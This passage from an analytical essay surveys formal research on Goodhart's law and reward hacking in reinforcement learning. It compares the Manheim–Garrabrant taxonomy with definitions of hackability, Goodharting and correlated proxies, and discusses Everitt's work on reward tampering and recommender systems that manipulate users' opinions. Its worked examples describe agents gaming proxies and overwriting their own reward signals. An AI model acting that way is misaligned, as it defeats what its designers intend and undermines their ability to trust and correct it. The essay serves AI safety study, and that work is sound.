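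Without such cross-checks, they recommend quantilisation, which means choosing at random among the states with high observed rewards. The average loss per step is at most about 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1, if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, high rewards are plentiful, and the agent can stay in any state. They tested this on a small grid with four good tiles, worth 0.9 each, and one corrupt tile that appeared to be worth 1 but was worth nothing. A standard learning algorithm averaged a true reward of 0.009, while the best quantilising agent averaged 0.77. With only one good tile, the best quantilising agent averaged 0.38.

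The corruption function C need not be read as a causal account of the error. Everitt and colleagues note that one could equally define the model with two reward functions and treat corruption as the difference between them. Skalse and colleagues compare the same kind of pair. A broken sensor and a badly written scoring rule can have the same C, which Everitt and colleagues intended because they wanted to unify such errors. Their paper cannot have drawn on the taxonomy, which appeared months later. It mentions Goodhart's law once, to explain why an agent should not optimise its reward too hard.

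### Diagrams of what an agent can control

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) represents an agent's situation as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Square nodes are the agent's decisions, utility nodes are what it maximises, and the rest are other facts about the world. Such a diagram can record whether a decision raises a measure by advancing the goal or by a path that bypasses it, which two reward functions alone do not show. In Manheim and Garrabrant's exam example, lessons raise scores by helping students learn, while dictating the answers raises scores without any learning.

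The 2019 paper identifies which variables an agent would benefit from being able to set. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) notes that these include variables the agent cannot influence. For example, a system that recommends posts might get more clicks if its users had originally held different opinions, but it can't change what those original opinions were.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, therefore define an *instrumental control incentive*. Imagine that the agent could choose its effect on a variable X separately from all its other effects. It has the incentive if, for every optimal policy, some such choice would change its expected utility:

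E[U with X as it would be under decision d] ≠ E[U]

They prove that a diagram with a single decision permits this incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility.

In the recommendation example, the posts shown affect the user's later opinions, which affect clicks, so the system may have an incentive to manipulate those opinions. The designers could instead reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. This removes the causal path through later opinions, provided the predictions don't include the effects of earlier posts.

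*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) applies the diagrams to an agent that can alter its own reward function. In the paper's grid world, the reward function initially favours rocks, although the designers want diamonds. Visiting the user corrects the mistake, and standing on certain tiles changes the reward settings. An agent that maximises observed reward makes both rocks and diamonds valuable and collects both.

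One remedy is for the agent to judge future outcomes by its present reward function, so that it gains nothing just by changing the function. But if it also plans for how its later self will behave, it avoids the user, keeps the mistaken function and gathers rocks. If it ignores future changes to the function, it doesn't avoid the user, and it gathers diamonds as intended.

Everitt and colleagues observe that a standard MDP is not enough to identify tampering, because someone must first specify which part of the environment is the reward function. Their remedies do not fix a reward function that was badly designed from the start. For example, they would not stop the boat in the lagoon from circling, because it never tampered with its score.

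More generally, a missing path in these diagrams rules out an incentive, but a path shows only that an incentive is possible, not how strong it is. The exam diagram therefore shows that dictation could raise scores, but not whether a teacher would prefer it to teaching.

Everitt and his coauthors built these diagrams from Judea Pearl's theory of causality and from influence diagrams, an older tool for human decision-making. The tampering paper cites Demski and Garrabrant on agents that are part of their own environment, but it doesn't cite Manheim and Garrabrant.

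### The dog and the barometer

*Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2020) cites Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy and uses it to classify its problem as causal Goodhart, specifically metric manipulation.

A dog in Scotland wants to walk in the sun. It can see a barometer but not the air pressure, and it can wait, press a button that sets the barometer to high, or leave with or without a coat. With Ashton's probabilities, a genuine high reading means an 82% chance of sun, so leaving without a coat earns 5.12 on average. If the dog presses the button, the barometer also reads high, but the chance of sun is only 50%, so leaving without a coat earns 0 on average.

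Ashton trained two standard algorithms, DQN and A2C, on the problem ten times each. DQN learned to press the button in all ten runs and averaged a reward of 2.05. A2C learned to wait for a genuine high reading in all ten and averaged 4.15. When Ashton let the algorithms see the pressure, neither learned to press the button.

Ashton suggests, but does not test, that DQN learns from a store of past experiences that does not record whether the dog had just pressed the button. It therefore mixes the good walks after genuine readings with the disappointing ones after false readings. A2C learns only from experience under its current policy, which may keep the two apart.

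The dog's reward is the true reward, and the proxy is the barometer, which the algorithm wrongly treats as a means to good weather. A definition that compares a proxy reward with a true reward doesn't cover this failure, because the two rewards are identical here. The failure comes from missing information about the state, and Ashton acknowledges that a model with hidden variables would suit the problem better than an ordinary MDP.

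### Does training cause more causal failure than selection?

Under Garrabrant's test, a failure is causal if it disappears when one samples instead of intervening. Developers of language models can sample, by picking the best of n answers, or intervene, by training the model to produce highly rated answers, which changes the process that generates them. Researchers in a forum discussion disagreed about whether training therefore leads to more causal failure than sampling does.

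The argument against training is that human raters often prefer an impressive made-up answer to "I don't know". In a language model's pretraining text, passages that look well reasoned also tend to be coherent and consistent with other information. Selection preserves this correlation, but training may strengthen what makes answers look impressive without strengthening what makes them true.

One participant illustrated this with a three-part model. Part A affects both truth and persuasion, B affects only truth, and C affects only persuasion. Suppose the parts have equal weight and their outputs average 1, 1 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The typical answer then scores 1 for persuasion and 0.67 for truth. Picking the most persuasive of about 36 answers raises persuasion to 2 and truth to 1.17. Training that can only shift weight between the parts puts it all on C, which also raises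 persuasion to 2 but reduces truth to 0.

Other participants doubted that real training is so restricted. Developers usually add a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. In the ideal case, training with this penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. This only reweights answers the model could already give, much as selection does, so the argument about causes no longer applies. It is less clear whether a real network gets close to this ideal, because it is trained on ratings for only a small sample of answers and may generalise badly from them.

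Even the ideal result can be less safe than selection. Suppose a model produces a million ordinary sentences with equal probability, their rewards range evenly from 0 to 100, and one faulty sentence has a reward of 100,000. Choosing at random among sentences with rewards above 99 gives the faulty one a chance of about 1 in 10,000. Under the exponential formula, keeping its chance below a half requires β to exceed about 7,200. The best ordinary sentence is then only 1.4% more likely than the worst, so training has barely changed the model's preference among ordinary sentences. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved a general result of this kind at NeurIPS 2024. As Majka and El-Mhamdi summarise it, when rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy always combines an arbitrarily high proxy reward with a small KL penalty and a low true reward.

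But this failure comes from one extreme error, not from an intervention that breaks a correlation, so it doesn't support the original causal argument. Neither does the available experiment, in which Gao and colleagues found a similar relationship between proxy and gold scores for selection and training, although training moved the model further from its original behaviour at the same proxy score. One participant suspected that selection seems safer only because nobody selects hard enough to match the ratings of a trained model.

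The researcher who began the argument felt only slightly better about training after these replies. The disagreement depends on what training changes inside a network, which nobody in the discussion could specify.

### People who respond to a model

When a bank or a government uses a model to make decisions about people, those people have a reason to change the data it uses. Charles Goodhart returned to this problem with the economist Christopher Hennessy in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023). Majka and El-Mhamdi describe their setting as one where a regulator makes a prediction from features that people can manipulate to get a more favourable decision. Hennessy and Goodhart started from the Lucas critique in economics and aimed to make models robust by including people's responses.

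A small example shows why the responses matter. A lender predicts each applicant's quality from one feature, which equals quality when nobody manipulates it. Once the lender uses the feature, applicants inflate it in proportion to its weight in the model, some more easily than others. Let quality and ease of manipulation be independent, each with a variance of 1, and let the lender correct for the average inflation.

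| Lender's approach | Weight on the feature | Mean squared error after people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the feature | 0 | 1 |
| Fit the model to honest data | 1 | 1 |
| Refit repeatedly to manipulated data | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Anticipate the response | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The model that was perfect on honest data becomes useless when the lender applies it. People inflate the feature more as the lender gives it more weight, and differences in how much they inflate it act as noise. A lender who anticipates this gives the feature less weight than even a model fitted to the manipulated data would.

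*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) takes a similar approach with real data. It estimates how people will respond to a decision rule and includes that response in the model, so that predictions remain useful when the rule is public. The paper cites Goodhart's 1975 work for the law and compares its problem to setting taxes when people adapt to them.

These models cover the part of adversarial Goodhart that Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, in which the regulator's own rule creates the incentive, but they do not cover the treacherous turn.

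### Gaming or improvement?

In the lending example, inflating the feature never changes an applicant's quality. In real settings, people's responses to a measure may change the quality being measured. A pupil who expects an exam can study or memorise likely answers, and only studying improves the ability the exam is supposed to measure.

Research on such responses, known as strategic classification, at first treated them mainly as gaming. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use causal models to separate gaming from improvement. They prove that designing a classifier that encourages improvement requires solving a non-trivial causal inference problem. For example, a school that wants its exam to reward learning has to find out which changes in pupils' behaviour cause learning, and it may not be able to tell from past scores alone.

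Miller and colleagues connect the adversarial and causal categories in the forum taxonomy. Other people respond to the rule, but whether their response harms the goal depends on causal structure. Miller and colleagues started with strategic behaviour and found a causal problem in it, while Manheim and Garrabrant approached the link from the opposite direction.

*Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) builds the distinction into the learning algorithm. It drops the usual assumption that true outcomes stay fixed when people change their features, and it divides variables into causal, non-causal and unobserved. The algorithm therefore has to account for both how people respond to the classifier and how their outcomes change as a result.

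However, a feature can't always be classified as causal or non-causal. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) argues that people often change an observed feature by acting on something unobserved. A pupil's exam score may rise through studying or cheating, and the examiner sees the same score either way. The paper therefore uses a probabilistic model that does not label the feature as causal or non-causal.

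## What did the papers say about the taxonomy, and what else did they draw on?

All four conference papers on reward hacking cite Manheim and Garrabrant, but none cites Garrabrant's original forum post or uses the four categories in a definition, theorem or proof. Most of their ideas come from the economics of contracts, reinforcement learning theory and linear programming.

### Five citations

| Paper | Where it cites Manheim and Garrabrant | What it says about them |
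|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Related work | They give four distinct mechanisms by which systems overoptimise an objective |
| Skalse and colleagues | Related work | They list four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law |
| Skalse and colleagues | Discussion of implications | A reference for Goodhart's law, beside Goodhart's 1975 paper |
| Karwowski and colleagues | Related work | They elaborated on Goodhart's law |
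| *Correlated Proxies* | Related work | One of six works on reward hacking as a special case of Goodhart's law |

The two earlier papers mention that there are four mechanisms, but the two later ones do not. None of the five passages names a category.

None of the four papers uses Manheim and Garrabrant's notation for the goal, the metric and the regulator. Skalse and colleagues present their definition of reward hacking as the first formal one, and they do not compare it with Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of a Goodhart effect.

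The citation in *Correlated Proxies* is the loosest. It describes all six works as theoretical models of reward hacking, but one of them, Goodhart's paper on British monetary policy, contains no such model. Another is a 2019 blog post by the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, which applies the taxonomy to mistakes in specifying what an AI system should do. *Correlated Proxies* cites two works about the categories but does not use the categories itself.

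Skalse and colleagues cite Paul Christiano's 2019 Alignment Forum post *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* for the distinction between a reward function that specifies a task and one that encodes broad human values. Their warning about rewards for narrow tasks depends on this distinction, so the post has more to do with their argument than the taxonomy does. The citation also suggests that they didn't leave out Garrabrant's post just because it was a forum post. A likelier reason is that the 2018 paper had replaced it as the version to cite.

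### Missed chances to use the categories

In their introduction, Karwowski and colleagues ask what types of failure modes to expect from a misspecified proxy. The taxonomy is one answer, but at the end of the paper they leave the question for future work. They describe Goodharting as one important failure mode and say there may be others, whereas Garrabrant uses Goodhart's law to cover the whole family of failures.

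Karwowski and colleagues also cite Ashton's paper about the dog and the barometer for an example of a reinforcement learning system that is susceptible to Goodharting. They do not mention that Ashton classified that failure as causal Goodhart.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton, whose ICML 2023 paper on reward-model overoptimisation they also cite, did more with the taxonomy. Their paper discusses its results under four headings, one for each category. Gao and colleagues connect regressional Goodhart with noise in the reward model, and extremal Goodhart with answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. They do not expect adversarial Goodhart to have affected their results, because they consider their models too weak to carry out adversarial strategies. The categories only help to interpret the results, and the experiments do not depend on them.

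Some of the authors could also have learned of the categories second-hand. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and Skalse and colleagues both cite a paper by Rachel Thomas and David Uminsky on the dangers of relying on metrics. That paper summarises the taxonomy, but they cite it for its criticism of metrics, not for the summary.

### Incomplete contracts and side effects

A contract is incomplete if it does not cover every situation that might arise. Economists say such gaps occur because people make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and it is costly to think through every case and write it down. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell see similar problems in AI, where designers make errors, some sources of value are hard to measure, and engineering is expensive. Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield had already developed this comparison in a 2019 paper, *Incomplete contracting and AI alignment*.

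The comparison with contracts shaped the paper's mathematics. The proxy leaves out some of what people value, much as a contract leaves out some outcomes, and both of the paper's theorems about overoptimisation depend on this omission.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite Steven Kerr's 1975 management article, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, on the surprising effects of incentives. Kerr's article dates from the same year as Goodhart's conference paper, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell could have got the idea of a proxy that backfires from management research rather than from Goodhart.

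They also draw on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others that set out research problems for the field. They use two of its problems as examples: negative side effects, which occur when designers leave out features that seem irrelevant but turn out to matter, and reward hacking, which occurs when a system exploits loopholes in its reward function. Under these definitions, their own model is about side effects, because its proxy fails by leaving attributes out.

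Both of their remedies also have earlier sources. Holding every unmentioned attribute constant is an idealised version of a 2017 proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, who suggested penalising an AI system for making the world differ from how it would have been without the system. Updating the proxy follows work on systems that learn what people want by interacting with them, including several papers Hadfield-Menell had co-written. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say their results provide a theoretical justification for both approaches.

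Their reference list also shows why citations are weak evidence of influence. They twice cite OpenAI's post about the boat race for research on limiting an AI system's impact, which the post does not discuss. They probably meant to cite the next entry in the list, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which does discuss it.

### Reward shaping

A designer can sometimes change a reward function without changing how it ranks policies. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a general method for this, called potential shaping. The designer assigns each state a number Φ, its potential, and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ to

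R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the average potential of the starting states is zero, every policy keeps the same return.

In the miniature boat race, suppose the potential is 0 on the course and 2 in the lagoon. The boat then gains an extra 1 for entering the lagoon, loses 1 for each step it stays there, and loses 2 for leaving. The looper gains 1 by entering and loses a discounted total of 1 by staying. The ferry gains a discounted total of 4/3 from its trips into the lagoon and loses the same amount from its trips out. The racer never leaves the course, so its rewards do not change.

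Skalse and colleagues build their definition on earlier work that studied when two reward functions are equivalent. Unhackability relaxes that equivalence condition.

The proof of their Theorem 1 also uses potential shaping. The theorem says that a non-trivial proxy is unhackable over all policies only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does. The proof needs the possible occupancy measures to have no more dimensions than the policies. A policy in the boat race has two free numbers, the probability of staying in each state, but an occupancy measure has four entries. Some changes to the rewards, given by potential shaping, never affect any return, so the four entries cannot all vary independently. This removes one dimension. The entries also always add up to the same total, which removes another and leaves two.

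Skalse and colleagues rely on potential shaping in their proof, but none of the paper's results depend on its sentence about Manheim and Garrabrant.

They also drew on research into what reward functions can express. Jan Leike and colleagues had shown in 2018 that a suitable reward function can make any desired behaviour optimal. Skalse and colleagues give a simple version for MDPs, in which every action the desired policy sometimes takes earns 0 and every other action earns −1. This guarantees only that the desired policy ranks first, but hackability also depends on how the reward function ranks the other policies. David Abel and colleagues had found in 2021 that some such rankings cannot come from any reward function of the usual kind.

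### Linear programming

Linear programming is the study of how to maximise a linear function under linear constraints. Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook on MDPs shows that finding the best policy is a problem of this type. The task is to choose the occupancies η that maximise η · R, subject to two conditions:

Σₐ η(s′, a) − γ Σₛ,ₐ τ(s′ | s, a) · η(s, a) = μ(s′) for every state s′

η(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state s and action a

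The first condition requires the time an agent spends in a state to match how often it starts or arrives there. In the boat race, the total occupancy of staying on the course and leaving it, minus half the total occupancy of the two actions that lead to the course, must equal 1 because the boat starts there. The same calculation for the lagoon must give 0. These two equations fix the plane of the race's triangle. The second condition sets the triangle's sides, and one of the occupancies is zero along each side.

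Karwowski and colleagues describe the path of training using ideas from the same field. Their definition of steepest ascent comes from a 1981 paper by Denel, Fiorot and Huard on solving linear programs. They also show that every occupancy measure is a mixture of the occupancy measures of deterministic policies, using a result closely related to one that Eugene Feinberg and Uriel Rothblum published in 2012. One can split the occupancy measure of any randomised policy into that of a deterministic policy and a remainder that randomises less, then keep splitting the remainder until no randomness is left. The coin-flipper, for example, takes only one split because it is a mixture of the racer and the looper.

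Researchers in linear programming were therefore studying steepest-ascent paths decades before anyone used them to explain reward hacking. Karwowski and colleagues added a second linear function, the true reward, and examined how it changes along a path determined by the proxy.

Potential shaping appears here too, in an appendix where they note that the reward vectors at right angles to the polytope are exactly the ones that shaping can generate. The projection they use to compare reward functions therefore removes any difference due to shaping. The overlap with the earlier paper is unsurprising because Joar Skalse co-wrote both.

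The pattern called Goodharting had already appeared in experiments. Skalse and colleagues point to plots by Borja Ibarz and colleagues (2018) and Alexander Pan and colleagues (2022) in which the true reward rises along with the proxy and then suddenly collapses. Karwowski and colleagues present the initial rise as part of what Goodhart's law predicts, although neither Goodhart's sentence nor its popular form includes that rise.

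In another appendix they describe Goodhart's law as "qualitatively well-described" and say that a systematic analysis needs a quantitative measure. Perhaps they did not use the taxonomy because they saw it as part of a verbal description that was already good enough, though they cite nobody at that point.

### Reward learning and lists of examples

*Correlated Proxies* develops its definition mainly in response to other formal work, especially the definition of hackability. Its comparison of a policy with a reference policy resembles the penalty that developers already used in RLHF. Its method for estimating how much two policies' occupancies differ follows Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon's 2016 work on teaching agents to imitate demonstrations.

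Research on learned reward functions provides another reason to measure correlation under a reference policy. Developers usually fit a reward function to ratings of an existing model's behaviour, so the function should be fairly accurate for behaviour of that kind. An appendix to *Correlated Proxies* shows that if the mean squared error under the reference policy is at most a fraction ε of the variance of the true reward, the correlation between the two rewards is at least 1 − ε. For example, if the error is 10% of the variance, the correlation is at least 0.9.

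The traffic, pandemic and glucose environments come from Pan and colleagues, who had also sorted misspecified reward functions into types. *Correlated Proxies* mentions those types in the same paragraph as the taxonomy but bases its definition on neither classification.

Lists of examples were another common source. In 2018 Krakovna published a list of cases in which AI systems had gamed their objectives, and in 2020 a longer discussion with colleagues. Skalse and colleagues, Karwowski and colleagues, and *Correlated Proxies* each cite one of the two. Examples help theorists because a good definition should cover them, but theorists can use them without deciding which mechanism caused each failure.

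### Courtesy or common background?

The authors may have cited Manheim and Garrabrant mainly as a courtesy, because readers expect a paper on bad proxies to mention their well-known taxonomy. Or the authors may have known the forum's ideas so well that those ideas shaped their work more than the citations suggest.

The citations of the taxonomy were probably a courtesy, since every definition and theorem would stand without them. The evidence for a common background comes more from the researchers' affiliations and vocabulary. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and Skalse was affiliated with the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford when the 2023 preprint appeared. Both institutions did research on the risks of advanced AI. Skalse and colleagues refer to "perverse instantiations", a term from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.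 They also suggest quantilisers as an alternative to maximising a reward, as Demski and Garrabrant do for extremal failure.

Some of the papers echo the taxonomy paper more closely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell title their central section "Overoptimization", a word Manheim and Garrabrant use in the first sentence of their abstract. That abstract also describes a metric that can improve a system until further optimisation becomes ineffective or harmful, which is close to the pattern that Karwowski and colleagues later measured.

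But a researcher could learn about overoptimisation, quantilisers and curves that rise and then fall without knowing how the taxonomy distinguishes its four categories, such as extremal and causal failure. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer who called the subject of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper "accepted lore" presumably meant the general danger of optimising a bad proxy, which people knew about long before 2017.

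Skalse also explained unhackability in a post on the forum, and Karwowski and colleagues announced their paper in another, where one of them replied to objections. They clearly saw the forum's readers as part of their audience. But the posts came after the research, so they cannot show what the researchers had read when they began it.

Early drafts would be better evidence. For instance, if a draft started from extremal Goodhart and the term disappeared before publication, that would support the common-background reading. So would an author's recollection of trying to formalise one of the categories. A citation added only at a reviewer's request would suggest courtesy. ICLR publishes its reviews and the authors' replies, so anyone can look for such a request. A late request is unlikely to explain the citation in Karwowski and colleagues' paper, because the 2023 preprint already includes it.

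## Did the formal definitions keep the four distinctions?

The taxonomy sorts failures by their cause. The definitions in Skalse et al., Karwowski et al. and Laidlaw et al. depend only on how much proxy and true reward each policy earns, so they lose most of the taxonomy's distinctions. The definitions also differ on which cases count as failures.

### Three lists of policies

Suppose an agent has only three policies, and the proxy and true rewards correlate under the reference policy. Each list below starts with the reference policy and moves up in proxy return, as training would. Each pair gives the proxy return, then the true return.

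| Policies | Do any two policies change order? | Does true return end below its peak? | Does it end below the reference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 0) | Yes | Yes, by 2 | Yes |
| (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 1.5) | Yes | Yes, by 0.5 | No |
| (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 3) | Yes | No | No |

The three questions correspond to hackability, Goodharting and the definition in *Correlated Proxies*. All three definitions count the first list as a failure. On the second list, true return falls from its peak but ends above the reference. On the third, the first step of training lowers true return, so the pair of rewards is hackable, but full optimisation reaches the best policy. If training stopped at the middle policy, Laidlaw and colleagues would call that policy reward hacking, because it earns less true return than the reference. They still wouldn't call the proxy hackable, because that depends only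 on the policies with the highest proxy return.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe states of the world instead of policies. If the u in "u-costly" is the starting utility, their question is roughly the one in the last column.

When training starts at the reference policy, the definitions differ only in strictness. A final policy with lower true return than the reference is also below the peak true return reached in training, and it forms a hackable pair with the policy at that peak. This ordering doesn't hold if training starts elsewhere. Suppose the reference is a human driver with a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 2, and training takes a random driver from (0, 0) to (3, 1). True return never falls during training, so there is no Goodharting, but the trained driver is worse than the human.

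The first and third lists also illustrate a distinction that the four categories lack. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* suggests separating rewards whose maximum is in the wrong place from rewards whose maximum is right but whose incentives mislead the agent along the way. In one example of the second kind, an agent was learning to navigate a room where penalties were plentiful and rewards hard to reach, so it learned to end its attempts quickly by walking out of bounds. Hackability covers both kinds of mistake, while a drop at full optimisation occurs only when the maximum is in the wrong place.

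### Four explanations for the same numbers

Suppose the policies in the first list are three teaching plans at a school. The proxy is exam scores and the true reward is learning. The third plan produces the highest scores, but its pupils learn nothing. There are at least four possible explanations:

- The examiners made random marking errors, which happened to favour the third plan.
- Practice questions usually go along with learning, but the third plan consists of nothing else.
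- The teacher dictates the answers.
- The pupils want good marks for little work, and they start sharing answers when they hear that the school judges the plan by its scores.

Under the taxonomy, these four cases would be regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial, in that order. Their returns are the same, so each formal definition classifies them all the same way.

Noise would rarely produce numbers this bad. With the standard normal noise used earlier, a proxy value of 3 comes with a goal value of 0 or less in only about one in 60 cases. Regressional Goodhart describes the average case. The formal definitions compare two fixed reward functions, so they don't distinguish an unlucky draw from a typical one.

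### What the taxonomy's own tests show

Garrabrant tests whether the failure disappears when one samples instead of intervening, whether the goal keeps rising on average as the proxy rises, and whether another agent is involved. The table applies these tests to the four main definitions.

| | Attributes left out of the proxy | Hackable pair | Goodharting | Correlated proxy that does worse than the reference |
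|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Absent: nothing in the model is random. | Included but not separate: noise that reverses any ranking makes the pair hackable, even if a higher proxy is still better on average. | Mostly excluded: if true reward keeps rising, there is no drop. | Mostly excluded: noise wastes some effort, but the result usually still beats the reference. |
| Extremal | Closest match: the loss comes at high proxy values, as the budget runs out. | Included but not separate: a reversal between two low-scoring policies counts as much as one at the top. | Partly kept: the fall comes with stronger optimisation, but nothing defines ordinary behaviour. | Mostly kept: the reference defines ordinary behaviour, but the failure need not involve unfamiliar behaviour. |
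| Causal | Absent: picking the possible state with the highest proxy gives the same failure. | Not separate: both returns are effects of the policy, however someone finds it. | Not separate: sampling enough random policies leads to the same corner. | Not separate: faking a measurement and pushing a real one too far both count. |
| Adversarial | Absent: only the robot acts, and it pursues only the proxy. | Absent: other agents are part of a fixed environment and cannot respond to the choice of proxy. | Absent: a response would change the polytope, which the theory holds fixed. | Absent: the reference shows how others behave before they react to the proxy. |

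Noise is harder to place than the table suggests. Karwowski and colleagues made their proxies by mixing the true reward R₀ with a second random reward R₁. Dividing the mixture (1 − t)R₀ + tR₁ by 1 − t leaves its ranking of policies unchanged and gives

R₀ + [t/(1 − t)] · R₁

The proxy here is the goal plus a random error, much like Garrabrant's formula for regressional failure. The two rewards are partly related, because both are usually higher in the states that end a run. The proxy is wrong mainly because of noise, so the source of the failure is regressional. But true reward falls because of the limits on what a policy can do, and that pattern is extremal.

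*Correlated Proxies* comes closest to the idea of extremal failure. Laidlaw and colleagues explain hacking as a move into states and actions that the reference policy rarely produces, where the correlation breaks down. But their definition doesn't require such a move. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between three actions, A, B and C, with proxy rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and true rewards of 0, 1 and 0. The reference policy chooses them 10%, 60% and 30% of the time. The correlation between proxy and true reward is then 0.41, so the proxy qualifies under the definition. The policy with the best proxy return always chooses A, and its true reward is 0, compared with 0.6 for the reference policy. This counts as hacking, even though the reference policy chose A often enough for an observer to see that it earns a high proxy reward and no true reward.

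The sampling test for causal failure doesn't separate the cases in *Correlated Proxies* either. The robot in the sprinkler changes the measurement but not the plants, which seems causal. The cars on the on-ramp actually raise average speed by stopping, which seems extremal. But both failures disappear in samples from the reference policy's runs and return in samples from all possible policies.

Mateusz also distinguishes between causal models that are wrong from the start, those that go out of date, and those that stop working because of the agent's intervention. An MDP does not represent these differences. Its transition probabilities never change and already include every effect of the agent's actions, so only the proxy can be wrong.

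All four definitions could also be classed as adversarial failure, with the trained agent as the adversary, but the category would then no longer separate anything. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a cobra effect in which a regulator adds its metric to an agent's goals, and the agent then selects on that metric too hard. An agent that had no goals to begin with would end up with the metric as its only goal. That is true of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot and of any agent that simply maximises a proxy, so all of them would count as adversaries. This classification also leaves out the treacherous turn, in which the system has a goal other than the proxy. The system's policy could appear in the lists above, with a high proxy return and a low true return, but the lists don't record its goal.

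### Three shapes of possible outcomes

Garrabrant's disc, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's budget and Karwowski and colleagues' polytope all limit what is possible, and so determine the result of hard optimisation. The disc and the budget are especially similar because the budget in the recommendation example also limits a sum of squares.

To compare all three, plot every possible outcome on a graph, with the proxy on the horizontal axis and the goal on the vertical axis. In the simplified recommendation system, the proxy P is 2a and true utility G is 2a + 2c. The limit a² + c² ≤ 50 therefore becomes

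P² + (G − P)² ≤ 200

which is a tilted ellipse. The miniature boat race gives a triangle whose corners are the returns of the racer, the looper and the ferry.

| Model | Shape | Outcome with the highest proxy (proxy, goal) | Outcome with the highest goal (proxy, goal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrabrant's disc, radius 5 | Disc | (5, 0) | (0, 5) |
| Recommendation system | Tilted ellipse | (14.1, 14.1) | (10, 20) |
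| Boat race, lagoon reward 3 | Triangle | (3, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Boat race, lagoon reward 1.5 | Triangle | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |

Full optimisation leads to the rightmost point of the shape. On a disc or an ellipse, the rightmost point is never the highest, because the edge is vertical at the rightmost point and horizontal at the highest. Full optimisation on these shapes therefore misses the best outcome unless the proxy ranks outcomes exactly as the goal does. A triangle can have one corner that is both rightmost and highest, so an imperfect proxy can still lead to the best policy. This happens in the boat race when the lagoon reward is 1.5, and it helps explain why most of Karwowski and colleagues' runs showed no drop.

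### Is a boundary enough to make a failure extremal?

There is a good case for calling the failures in the budget and polytope models extremal Goodhart. Garrabrant used the disc to illustrate that category, and in all three models a boundary determines the result of hard optimisation.

The recommendation system also fits what Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. When the budget is fully used, true utility is P + √(200 − P²), where P is the proxy value. At the starting point, where P is 2, utility rises by 0.86 for each unit of proxy. Designers who assumed this rate stayed constant would expect a utility of 26.4 at the highest proxy value, but would get 14.1.

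The remedies are similar too. Garrabrant recommends quantilisation for extremal failure. Marklund and colleagues group research on quantilisers with the work of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and of Karwowski and colleagues, as ways to limit optimisation power.

The case against the label is that neither formal model includes the ordinary worlds in which someone observed a correlation. The designers in the recommendation example left out well-being because it was hard to measure, so nobody extrapolated a trend too far. Return in an MDP is also linear in occupancy, so the relation between behaviour and reward is the same everywhere. The fall in true return need not come at an extreme, either. With a lagoon reward of 3, the boat reaches the edge of its triangle while it still behaves almost at random, and under Boltzmann rationality its true return falls from the beginning.

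The objection about linearity would also rule out Garrabrant's disc, because nothing changes at its rim either. The same rule determines which points are possible throughout the disc, and the problem starts only because the selector reaches its limit. If the disc is an example of extremal Goodhart, so is the ellipse, and so is the triangle when true return rises before it falls. The absence of ordinary worlds is a better objection. Without them, "extremal" describes the shape of the loss but doesn't explain why anyone trusted the proxy.

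### Gaming and tampering

Machine-learning researchers often use a different distinction, between gaming a reward and tampering with it. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) say in *Specification gaming* that a system games a specification when it satisfies the specification literally without achieving the intended result. Their examples include a student who copies another student's homework. Tampering means corrupting the process that produces the reward, for instance by interfering with a sensor or with the memory that stores the score. A student who changed the marks in the teacher's records would be tampering.

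Skalse and colleagues call this distinction "somewhat imprecise". Suppose the boat could overwrite its own score counter. If the state records the counter's contents, the designers could write a reward function that penalises overwriting. Leaving out that penalty would be an ordinary oversight, like failing to foresee the lagoon. Either way, there is a policy with a high proxy return and a low true return.

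Skalse and colleagues are right about the mathematics, but circling in the lagoon and overwriting the counter need different repairs. A better scoring rule would stop the boat from circling, but a boat that could overwrite the counter could ignore the rule. Protecting the counter would stop the overwriting but not the circling. An ordinary MDP can't show which repair is needed, because it doesn't separate the reward function from the rest of the environment.

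### Matching the categories to stages of design

Tampering resembles causal Goodhart, since both raise the measure without advancing the goal. Krakovna and Kumar (2019) made this connection in a forum post, *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart’s Law*, where they tried to match the whole taxonomy to stages in building a system. At each stage, the objective can drift further from what the designer wants.

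| From | To | What can go wrong | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer wants | The best proxy that the chosen formalism allows | The formalism is too simple to express the goal | Regressional |
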